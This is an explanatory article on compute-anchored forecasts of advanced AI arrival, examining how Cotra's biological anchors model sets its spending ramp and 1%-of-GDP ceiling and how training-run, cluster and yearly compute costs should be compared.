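# How the assumed funder changes spending ceilings in compute-anchored AI timeline models

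## How compute-anchored forecasts turn money into a date

A compute-anchored forecast estimates when advanced AI will arrive by assuming that computation is the scarcest input. The forecaster estimates how much arithmetic a computer would have to do to produce such a system, then looks for the year when somebody could afford it. The best-known example is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose funding areas include risks from AI. Forecasters have since replaced many of Cotra's numbers, but some of the forecasts debated in 2026 keep the same basic structure and still rely on an estimate of the most money anyone would spend on producing a single AI model.

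### What a dollar buys

Developers train a modern AI model by starting with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with random internal settings, and running it on many examples while software adjusts the settings towards better answers. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's lay summary of Cotra's report, describes this as a brute-force and costly substitute for writing out instructions. The cost grows with the size of the network and the length of the task, since a million attempts at an hour-long task take far more processing than a million attempts at a one-second task.

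A training run is the single continuous computation that produces a model. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters mostly talk in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

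Price-performance is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. It has risen for decades as chips have improved. In the episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says the price of a given amount of computation has fallen by an average of around 30% a year over the past ten years, which halves it about every two years. The trend can reverse temporarily. When Wiblin recorded the episode in July 2026, the rent for an NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since the previous December, probably because demand for AI was growing faster than the supply of chips. A forecaster who extends the long-run trend therefore assumes that buyers of computation do not bid up its price.

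Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Cotra's main source for this, as Astral Codex Ten quotes her, was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image-recognition models from different years. The best 2019 design needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, a 2012 design, to match AlexNet's accuracy, a saving that did not depend on better chips.

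Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in one number, the FLOP of a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If algorithms have become four times as efficient, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁶. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose 2026 model still relies on effective compute, points out that nobody can measure the gain from algorithms without first choosing a test of ability, because the gain is defined as reaching "equal" ability with less computation. The group also finds it increasingly doubtful that a single figure for training computation determines how capable a model is. Effective compute is still a workable unit for forecasts that span many orders of magnitude.

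### Where the lines cross

A compute-anchored forecast needs four inputs: the training requirement, price-performance, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend. The training requirement is the FLOP needed to train the system in question with a given year's algorithms. Willingness to spend is the most that any funder would pay for the computation of one training run in a given year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, treats the last three inputs as the affordability side of Cotra's model and calls that side relatively straightforward, because existing trends can be extrapolated. The training requirement is much harder to estimate.

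This example uses invented numbers to show how the inputs combine. Suppose training the system would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's algorithms, nobody will pay more than $100 million for a run, and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP. The largest affordable run is then 10²⁶ FLOP, ten thousand times too small. Now suppose that every five years the budget grows tenfold, the number of FLOP a dollar buys grows fourfold, and better algorithms cut the required FLOP to a quarter.

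| Year | Budget for one run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 5 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 10 | $10 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 6.3 × 10²⁸ |

On a graph, affordable computation is a rising line and required computation a falling one. They cross shortly after year 9, and that crossing is the arrival date. Written out, it is the first year *t* in which

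S(t) × P(t) ≥ R ÷ A(t)

where S is willingness to spend, P is price-performance, R is the training requirement with base-year algorithms, and A is the factor by which algorithms have improved since then. Multiplying both sides by A gives S × P × A ≥ R, in which the left side is affordable effective compute and the right side stays fixed. Forecasters use both versions and they give the same date, as long as algorithmic progress goes into only one side.

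Since the three affordability inputs multiply together, a tenfold larger budget helps exactly as much as tenfold cheaper chips, but the inputs have different limits. Cotra assumed that computation would stop getting cheaper after about six more orders of magnitude, that algorithmic progress would also run out at some point, and that spending would eventually grow no faster than the economy. If the budget in the example stays at $1 billion from year 5 onwards, only cheaper chips and better algorithms can close the remaining gap, and the crossing moves from year 9 to about year 12½.

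### The biological anchors report

Cotra posted the *Draft report on AI timelines* online in September 2020, warning that many of the numbers were still in flux and that the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The report forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra defined it more precisely as AI that would make economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double in about two and a half years instead of about twenty-five.

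That definition describes an effect on the world without specifying the software that would cause it, so its cost is hard to estimate. Cotra therefore narrowed it to a single trained model that would have such an effect if people ran many copies of it everywhere. She used the year in which someone could afford to train that model as a proxy for the year of arrival. Cotra told Filan that the proxy could be wrong in either direction. A collection of cheaper, specialised models might transform the economy earlier, and a shortage of suitable data or training environments might delay arrival even after the computation became affordable.

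To estimate the training requirement, Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible with a finite amount of computation. Cotra's central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that a transformative model built in 2020 would need to be about ten times larger than that figure implies. The amount of training such a model needs is far less certain, so Cotra spread the probability over six hypotheses, the "anchors" of the title. Three of them assume a network of roughly brain size and differ in the "effective horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it.

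The FLOP estimates and weights below come from Epoch AI's summary. The dollar figures are those FLOP estimates divided by 3.8 × 10¹⁸, Cotra's 2022 estimate of the FLOP a dollar would buy in 2025, as given in Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. They all assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
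| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | $3 billion |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% | $26 trillion |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | $260 trillion |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | $8,000 trillion |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% | $2.6 million trillion |
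| Evolution | All neural computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | $26 billion trillion |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

The last column shows roughly where the spending assumption can matter. If the lifetime anchor is right, a large technology company can already afford the training run, so the eventual spending ceiling makes no difference. If the evolution anchor is right, no budget is nearly enough without enormous improvements in chips and algorithms. An extra factor of ten or a hundred from the funder could bring the date forward by years in the wide range between these anchors, which holds most of the probability. Hadshar similarly cautions that Cotra's model is so sensitive to the training requirement that, for some values of it, the inputs on prices and spending hardly matter.

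Cotra combined the anchors with the affordability trends and estimated a probability of about 8% that the computation would be affordable before 2030, about 47% before 2050 and about 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

In August 2022 Cotra brought the median forward to about 2040, mainly by lowering the bar for the target. Cotra now thought that a model able to automate most of the work of AI research would be enough, since it would speed up all later progress, and that such a model would take less computation to train. Cotra also gave more weight to the chance that investment would rise as AI became more useful. However, Hadshar notes that in the same update Cotra considered a billion-dollar training run by 2025 slightly less likely than before, because technology shares had fallen in 2022.

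According to Astral Codex Ten, the discussion had settled by 2026 on a range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, mostly because algorithms had improved faster than Cotra assumed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all the human researchers at a leading AI company would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. Other forecasts are still much longer. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that a panel of experts and experienced forecasters polled that spring gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals across most non-physical work.

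### The number that depends on the payer

One exercise gives an idea of how much the forecast date can depend on money. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records, answered questions about existential risk, including some on the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiments and the efficiency of algorithms. Hadshar and the institute's staff put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left the training requirement unchanged. This moved the median arrival date from 2050 to about 2090.

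Slower growth in spending accounted for more of that shift than any other input they changed. Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two and a half years. The superforecasters expected $35 million in 2024, and their answers implied a doubling time of 8.4 years. Many of them had applied a modest multiplier to the cost of recent training runs, whereas Cotra had asked how much an organisation could raise if it believed it was about to build transformative AI. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run to date was already above the superforecasters' figure for 2024, so 2090 deserves little weight as a forecast. But the exercise does show that two groups can accept the same training requirement and still reach dates decades apart, largely because they disagree about what people will pay.

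The tournament questions concerned how quickly spending would rise, but a forecaster must also set a ceiling on spending for one training run. Cotra set it at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, by analogy with the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Those were US government programmes, while the model has a generic funder who pays whatever the spending line allows. A company has to find the money from its earnings, lenders or shareholders, whereas a government can tax, and several companies or governments could pool their money. There is no obvious reason for all of them to stop at the same sum, so the ceiling depends on who is paying.

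## The spending forecast in the 2020 biological anchors model

Cotra's spending forecast uses four numbers. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that cost initially doubles every two years. It cannot exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which grows by 3% a year. All amounts are in inflation-adjusted 2020 dollars. Cotra based the starting cost and doubling time on what technology companies could afford, and the 1% cap on government programmes. The assumed funder therefore changes from companies to governments during the forecast, although the model has no step for this change.

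### The formula and the year the ceiling binds

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, split the argument into four parts and released a template spreadsheet alongside them, with separate best-guess, conservative and aggressive forecasts. Part 4 contains the case for the spending numbers, and the template has a cell for each one. In the simplest reading, willingness to spend *t* years after 2025 is the smaller of two amounts:

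S(t) = min( $1 billion × 2^(t/2), 1% × GDP(t) )

where GDP(t) is the 2025 figure multiplied by 1.03^t. The amount on the left is the ramp, which doubles every two years, and the amount on the right is the ceiling. If US GDP in 2025 is about $24 trillion in 2020 dollars, the ceiling begins at $240 billion, far above what anyone is paying in that year of the model.

| Year | Ramp | Ceiling | Willingness to spend |
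|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $240 billion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $278 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $323 billion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $374 billion | $181 billion |
| 2045 | $1,024 billion | $433 billion | $433 billion |
| 2050 | $5,793 billion | $503 billion | $503 billion |

The ceiling binds, meaning that it starts to hold spending below the ramp, when 2^(t/2) = 240 × 1.03^t. Taking logarithms gives

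t = ln 240 ÷ (½ ln 2 − ln 1.03) ≈ 17.3

so the ceiling binds in about 2042, at roughly $400 billion for one run.

That year hardly depends on the GDP figure, since an economy 10% larger would delay it by less than four months. It depends much more on the spending ramp. Starting from $300 million, as in Cotra's conservative forecast, would delay it by nearly four years, and a faster ramp would make it much earlier. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* uses Cotra's 1% of GDP, or $233 billion at 2021 GDP, as a threshold and estimates when the most expensive training run will cross it. Naively extending the historical trend from Epoch AI's $3.27 million estimate for Google's Minerva model gives 2032. Costs roughly triple every year on that trend but rise by about 41% a year on Cotra's ramp. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox's 2025 assessment also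 found that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute.

The binding year matters because spending accounts for so much of the growth in affordable compute before it. Between 2025 and 2042, the budget for a run grows about 400-fold in the model. Cotra also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, which multiplies the FLOP per dollar by about 120 over the same period. After 2042, spending doubles only about every 23 years and grows by a further factor of 5.5 by 2100, so nearly all of the increase in affordable effective compute during that period has to come from better chips and algorithms.

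### Two years or two and a half

Accounts of the model differ on how fast spending grows. In Epoch AI's summary, on which Cotra gave feedback, spending doubles every two years after 2025, and the public template uses the same doubling time. Hadshar's comparison with the forecasting tournament instead lists Cotra's value as two and a half years. It also describes growth slowing gradually until spending reaches 1% of GDP, after which spending grows at the same rate as the economy.

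In the passages of Part 4 that Hadshar quotes, Cotra reasoned that a company would pay $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, and concluded that the doubling time was "about two years". A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so the doubling time over those fifteen years is 2.26 years, which suggests that two years is a rounded figure. The two doubling times give different amounts for 2040 and different years for reaching the ceiling.

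| Doubling time | Cost of the largest run in 2040 | Ceiling binds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $181 billion | 2042 |
| 2.26 years | $100 billion | 2045 |
| 2.5 years | $64 billion | 2047 |

The source of the 2.5-year doubling time is unclear, and Hadshar admitted to being a bit confused about it in a separate personal commentary. It may simply be the entry in Cotra's best-guess spreadsheet. The template gives all six anchors equal weight, which Cotra did not, so at least some of its entries are placeholders. The figure could also be an average, since spending that doubles every two years until 2042 and then grows with GDP would double every 2.5 years on average between 2025 and 2047. The label in the spreadsheet fits this reading, because it describes the doubling time "at start of period (2025)", which allows for a later slowdown. However, when Cotra reviewed the comparison, she agreed that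 it made sense to apply the 2.5 years from 2025 onwards.

A gradual slowdown would also make it less clear when the ceiling takes effect. A simple curve of this kind is 1/S = 1/ramp + 1/ceiling, where spending S follows the ramp while it is small and bends towards the ceiling as it grows. This is an illustration and may differ from the curve in Cotra's spreadsheet. On this curve, spending reaches about $122 billion in 2040, half of the ceiling in 2042 and 90% of it in 2049. It differs from the sharp-cornered formula by at most a factor of two, which cheaper chips and better algorithms would make up in about a year. The formula with a two-year doubling is therefore a fair stand-in for the model, as long as 2042 is treated as approximate.

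### What the companies could pay

Cotra began the forecast in 2025 because she expected the cost of training runs to rise very quickly until then and more slowly afterwards. She guessed that in 2020 some company had already done an unpublished run two to eight times larger than the one for AlphaStar, a system from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft II. Such a run would have cost $2 million to $8 million. She estimated that to reach $1 billion by 2025, the cost would have to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of a company like Google.

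The evidence for that pace was weaker than it appeared. Hadshar traces it to a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, the company behind GPT-3. Epoch AI later found that the analysis had overstated the growth in computation and that the trend may already have been breaking down when OpenAI published it. However, Cotra's figure for 2025 already allows for some slowing. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. If the cost had kept quadrupling each year, it would have passed $1 billion in late 2023.

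Cotra's argument from budgets supports a sum smaller than $1 billion. She wrote that there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay for runs of "a few hundred million dollars" with only promising research and very modest commercial value to show for it. A billion-dollar run would presumably need a funder who expected more than that. Scott Alexander's review *Biological anchors* (2022) called the billion-dollar figure kind of absurd, given that OpenAI's founders had started the whole company with $1 billion.

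For the years after 2025 Cotra changed method. She stopped extending a trend and asked how much more a company would pay if it had already done a $1 billion run and now had the prospect of training a transformative model. Hadshar's quotations show the steps of the estimate:

1. At the end of 2019 Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. A handful of executives could release tens of billions of this fairly quickly.
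2. Large technology companies tended to have a market value of about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. A company might be able to borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a single risky project, which adds $100 billion to $500 billion.
3. If AI kept improving, these companies would grow as a share of the economy over the following twenty years and could raise more. Cotra therefore guessed that one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a transformative project by about 2040.
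4. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost two to ten times as much as the computation for the final run. This left about $100 billion for the run itself.

The doubling time is therefore calculated from two estimates rather than from an observed trend, and the estimate for 2040 is uncertain. A company with $50 billion to $100 billion in cash that borrowed another $100 billion to $500 billion would have $150 billion to $600 billion. Dividing that by an overhead factor of two to ten leaves $15 billion to $300 billion for the final training run. Cotra's estimate of $100 billion is within that range, and the growth she expected in these companies is a reason to favour the upper part of it.

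The high and low estimates of what a company can pay in 2040 lead to very different growth rates. If it can pay $300 billion, spending doubles every 1.8 years and reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP around 2040. If it can pay only $15 billion, spending doubles every 3.8 years and does not reach the ceiling until about 2061. The uncertainty is lopsided because the ceiling limits only the fast cases.

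### Why 1%, and 1% of what

Cotra's reference points for the 1% ceiling were the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which each cost more than 1% of a year's GDP in total over several years. She assumed the ceiling would grow 3% a year, close to the average growth of the US economy over the past few decades.

The GDP growth rate makes little difference to the year in which spending reaches the ceiling. If GDP stopped growing after 2025, spending would reach it about a year and a half earlier. The growth rate matters more in later decades, because 3% annual growth raises the ceiling from $240 billion in 2025 to about $2.2 trillion in 2100. Using a steady 3% also assumes that AI does not speed up economic growth before it becomes transformative. Some of the tournament forecasters Hadshar cites argued that AI's effect on the economy could raise the spending ceiling "arbitrarily high".

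Soon after Cotra posted the draft in 2020, a reader questioned the choice of a national economy, commenting that multinational corporations might well do the spending and that their fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. Replacing GDP with gross world product (GWP), the combined GDP of all countries, would raise the ceiling about fourfold. The reader thought this would add two to three doublings at most, or four to six years at one doubling every two years. That is how long spending would take to grow from the original ceiling to the higher one. The arrival date would move by less, since chips and algorithms improve in the meantime, and it would not move at all if the training run became affordable before spending reached the original ceiling.

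Cotra answered that she had considered using a fraction of GWP, but kept wanting to make the fraction smaller because she expected coordination to be weaker on a global scale than on a national one, even if companies were becoming more global. She used GDP because it offered more reference points, and said she felt pretty uncertain about the choice.

This answer is sensible but incomplete. US GDP is roughly a quarter of GWP, so 1% of GDP is about the same amount of money as 0.25% of GWP, and the choice between GDP and GWP matters less than the percentage used. However, the available reference points are national because governments ran the projects. Choosing GDP for its reference points therefore means modeling the funder on a state, even though Cotra's reply was about companies.

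Cotra also sketched a way to derive the ceiling from a company's interests. A forecaster could start with the surplus that a transformative model would create worldwide, which follows from the definition of transformative AI, and estimate how much of it the developer could keep as profit. The forecaster would also need to estimate the size of the leading firm over time, either as a share of the world economy or from the profits on earlier, smaller models. The forecaster could then use these estimates to calculate how much a rational firm would invest. Cotra thought there was a lot of room for a more detailed projection of this kind, but the 2020 model does not include one.

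The same reader doubted that the spending would be rational in that sense. Some of the value Microsoft captured, for example, went to global development because one of its owners became rich and chose to give the money away. If the money for transformative AI came from a similar budget for altruism or exploration, somebody might spend more than the expected profit justified. Cotra agreed that this could happen but thought a firm was more likely to spend less than the rational amount. Developing transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it, and the firm might be limited by how much capital it could raise.

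If Cotra is right about this, a company's spending ceiling depends on how much money it has or can raise, rather than on what the model would be worth. A model that made the world economy grow ten times faster would be worth far more than 1% of one country's GDP, so the rational budget might be larger than any lender or group of shareholders would supply. The ceiling would then be better estimated from the figures behind the spending ramp, such as cash, market value and borrowing capacity, which have no particular connection to 1% of GDP.

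### A company on the ramp and a state at the ceiling

Cotra's case for company spending ends at about $100 billion in 2040. In the simple formula, the largest run costs $400 billion by 2042, and the model's only support for that amount is the comparison with government programmes. Cotra does not explain who would pay for the increase. Alexander's review shows how easily an argument about company spending can come to rely on government spending. To judge whether a company might spend $100 billion on one model in 2040, *Biological anchors* compares the sum with the Manhattan Project at its height, when the US government was spending about 0.5% of GDP on it.

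A forecaster who assumed the same funder throughout would draw a different curve. If the funder is a company, spending should level off when the company runs out of cash and credit, whether or not that happens near 1% of GDP. At the 2042 ceiling, a company with revenue equal to 2% of US GDP would have to spend half a year's revenue on a single run. If the funder is a state, the ceiling has some historical support, but there is no basis for the gradual ramp, because a government that wanted a programme on the scale of Apollo would not have to wait seventeen years for company budgets to reach that level by repeated doubling. It could reach the ceiling within a few budget years of deciding to, and might spend almost nothing before that decision.

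One possible defence of the single line is that willingness to spend covers *any* funder, so the model can have companies lead while they are the biggest spenders and governments take over later. The reader who raised the question of GWP offered another defence. Alphabet has far fewer resources than a whole country, but it has no army or welfare system to pay for, so it could devote a much larger share of its resources to AI than a government could. The reader guessed that these two differences would roughly cancel out at about 1% of GDP. Companies and states would then have the same ceiling, but only by coincidence, and neither the reader nor Cotra worked out the numbers.

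In a personal commentary, Hadshar makes a different objection, that Cotra treated the megaproject precedents as a median rather than an upper bound. A country might make an effort on that scale, but governments might also stay out. For a company to spend 1% of GDP, wealth would have to become far more concentrated, which may or may not happen. Hadshar agreed that spending was unlikely to go above 1% but put the median lower.

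Cotra's estimate of project overheads strengthens this objection. If a whole project costs two to ten times as much as its final training run, a run at the 1% ceiling would be part of a project costing 2% to 10% of GDP, whereas the Manhattan and Apollo totals already include all project costs. In Cotra's favour, the ceiling describes what somebody would pay with a transformative model in reach, and neither a bomb nor a Moon landing promised a comparable financial return. This is a good reason to keep 1% as a possibility but a weaker reason to use it as the only value, because the formula then has the largest funder spending the full 1% in every year after 2042.

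Hadshar also considered the ramp too steep, and preferred a starting cost of $650 million and a doubling time of three years. With those values, spending would not reach 1% of GDP until about 2054, and the exact ceiling would matter less for any arrival date before then. With Cotra's ramp, a ceiling of 0.5% of GDP would take effect in about 2040, and a ceiling of 0.1% in 2035, at $32 billion. Cotra thought in 2020 that the largest companies could already find tens of billions from their cash alone. The median may well be below 1%, then, but 0.1% looks too low if a large company believes that transformative AI is within reach.

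## Whether the ceiling limits one run, a data centre or a year's budget

Cotra's ceiling applies to the computation for one training run, but most published figures on AI spending cover more than that. For example, Epoch AI's estimates imply that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2024 cost about $400 million at market rental rates. The chips would have cost several billion dollars to buy, and OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on computation for all purposes that year. A forecaster who compared the wrong amount with 1% of GDP would be off by a factor of ten or more.

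### Four measures of spending

Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- The amortised cost of a run is the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus the energy. A developer who rents the hardware pays rent instead, which also includes the owner's profit.
- The purchase price of the cluster is what somebody pays up front for the chips, servers and networking, and in some estimates for the building too.
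- A funder's yearly compute spending covers all the computation it uses in a year, including small experiments and answering users' requests. Capital expenditure is different again, because it counts the full price of new hardware in the year of purchase.
- The total cost of a programme covers several years of salaries, data, experiments and equipment. The Manhattan and Apollo totals are of this kind.

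Different parties may pay these sums. OpenAI owned hardly any hardware in 2024 and trained GPT-4.5 on a Microsoft cluster in Arizona, so OpenAI paid for the run while Microsoft had to fund the cluster. How much "the funder" can afford therefore depends on which company the forecaster means.

Cotra's model needs the amortised cost of a training run, because it multiplies dollars by the FLOP each dollar buys, which she forecasts at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for 2025. A $5 billion campus that trains one model for three months performs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar of the purchase price, about a sixtieth of her forecast. Her figure makes sense only if other work pays for the hardware over the rest of its life.

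In a projection of how many large models will be trained, Epoch AI defines investment in the largest training run as the cost of buying the cluster's hardware. Cotra's figure is the cost of using such hardware for a few months, so the two numbers can't be compared directly.

### Converting one measure into another

The conversion from a cluster to a run, and from a run to a yearly budget, takes five steps:

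1. Start with the purchase price of the cluster.
2. Divide it by the hardware's useful life in years, which gives the cost of owning the cluster for a year.
3. Multiply by the length of the run as a fraction of a year.
4. Add the cost of the energy. The result is the amortised cost of the run.
5. Divide by the share of the funder's compute spending that goes to its largest run. The result is the funder's yearly compute spending.

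The amortised cost of a run is C × L ÷ U + E, where C is the purchase price, L the length of the run, U the useful life and E the cost of energy. A programme's cost has no equally simple formula, because the forecaster has to add staff, data and every other use of computation over several years.

A campus of 100,000 H100 chips, roughly the largest size available in 2024, costs about $5 billion. If the hardware lasts three years, it costs $1.7 billion a year, or about $420 million for a three-month training run. On Epoch AI's power assumptions for such a cluster, each chip draws an average of about 1.3 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The run then uses 280 gigawatt-hours, which cost a little over $20 million at typical US industrial prices, bringing the total to about $440 million.

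Rental prices provide a check on the cost of this run. Its 219 million chip-hours would cost $438 million at $2 an hour, and about $330 million to $660 million at $1.50 to $3 an hour, so $500 million is a reasonable round number.

For a 2026 cluster, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has a similar capital cost of $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. The table repeats the calculation for a run that occupies a whole one-gigawatt site. Its last row assumes the largest run takes 6% of the funder's compute spending, which was about GPT-4.5's share of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

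| | 100,000 H100s, 2024 | One-gigawatt site, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $5 billion | $38 billion |
| Cost per year over a three-year life | $1.7 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Hardware cost of three months | $420 million | $3.2 billion |
| Energy for three months | $20 million | $150 million |
| Amortised cost of the run | $440 million | $3.3 billion |
| Funder's yearly compute spending | $7 billion | $55 billion |

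The useful life is the least certain number in this calculation. In Epoch AI's own model of a one-gigawatt site, the owner recovers 24% of the price of servers and networking each year, but only 13% of the price of the building, which lasts longer. Including operating costs, the site costs $8.5 billion a year, so three months cost $2.1 billion instead of $3.3 billion. Epoch AI calculates that the yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

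A data centre's cost per gigawatt depends on whether its size is measured by the power for its servers or for the whole facility. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, because cooling and other overheads use part of the supply.

On these figures, a cluster costs between 11 and 18 times as much as a three-month run on it. A nine-month run would reduce that ratio to between four and six. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. After that, developers could raise the cost of a run only by using more hardware or more expensive hardware.

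### What the largest runs have cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, measured how quickly the cost of a training run had grown. They selected 41 models from a database of 796 notable ones. Each of the 41 was released between late 2015 and the end of 2023 and was among the ten largest by training computation at release. For each model they estimated the chip-hours used and the price of the hardware.

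Instead of assuming a fixed useful life, they let the hardware lose about 28% of its value each year, in line with improvements in newer chips. Their formula is

amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the continuous rate of loss that corresponds to 28% a year. A new chip therefore loses value about as fast as it would under a three-year life. A chip that came out two years before the run enters the formula at roughly half its original price, so a run on older hardware looks cheap compared with what the cluster cost to buy.

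GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the sample. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its training run cost $40 million, including energy, and that the hardware cost $800 million. The hardware estimate is twenty times the estimate for the run, a ratio slightly above the range for new clusters.

They found that the amortised cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, they priced the same kinds of runs at cloud rental rates. These estimates were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same pace, by a factor of 2.5 a year. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than the cost of any single run. The estimates are weaker for runs on Google's TPU chips, which Google does not sell, so they had to infer chip prices from manufacturing costs and comparable chips. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew by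 a factor of about three a year. At 2.4 times a year, costs double about every nine months, compared with every two years on Cotra's ramp after 2025.

Cottier and colleagues extended this trend from GPT-4 and expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They also cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

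Public estimates for 2024 and 2025 are lower than Amodei's figure. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the midpoints of these ranges gives about $480 million. Multiplying their geometric means, which suit ranges this wide better, gives a little under $400 million. The cost would exceed $1 billion only if all three values were near the top of their ranges.

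Grok 4, from xAI, is the largest training run of 2025 with a published estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch got the same median cost from rental prices as from depreciation and electricity, but both methods use the same count of chip-hours, which is based on vague statements from xAI.

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run in 2025 therefore did not hold, as far as public evidence shows. In the 2020 dollars that Cotra used, Grok 4 cost about $400 million, or 40% of the forecast. That is a fairly small miss for a five-year forecast of such fast-growing costs, and an undisclosed run could have come closer. A reader who took the forecast to mean the price of the cluster would instead conclude that spending exceeded it, because the hardware for GPT-4 had already cost $800 million and developers were training on multibillion-dollar clusters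 by 2024.

Hardware prices were further from the forecast than spending was. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per 2020 dollar, a third of what Cotra had expected. Together, her spending and price figures implied a 2025 run of 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven to eight times Grok 4's compute.

The record seems to have changed little over the following year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. The trend that Cottier and colleagues found would have put the record at about $310 million in July 2025 and $740 million a year later. Grok 4's cost was above that trend when it came out, but by the summer of 2026 the record was below the trend.

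GPT-6 Astra may have closed the gap. OpenAI released it in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The chips were from NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, 2026). Neither article gives a cost, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details.

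A hundred thousand of these chips need about 200 to 250 megawatts of server power, a fifth to a quarter of the one-gigawatt site. At $8.5 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt-year, three months would cost about $400 million to $800 million and six months about $850 million to $1.6 billion. Astra's cost would have reached $1 billion after roughly four to seven months, depending mostly on how fast the hardware loses value. The forecast of $1 billion by the start of 2027 could therefore be right, but there is not enough published information to tell.

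### How developers divide their compute

The final run is a small part of what a developer spends on computation. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $3 billion on computation for training and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). It also reported $1 billion for research computation, a cost its accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion, which brings research and development to $5 billion and the total to $6.8 billion. The figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

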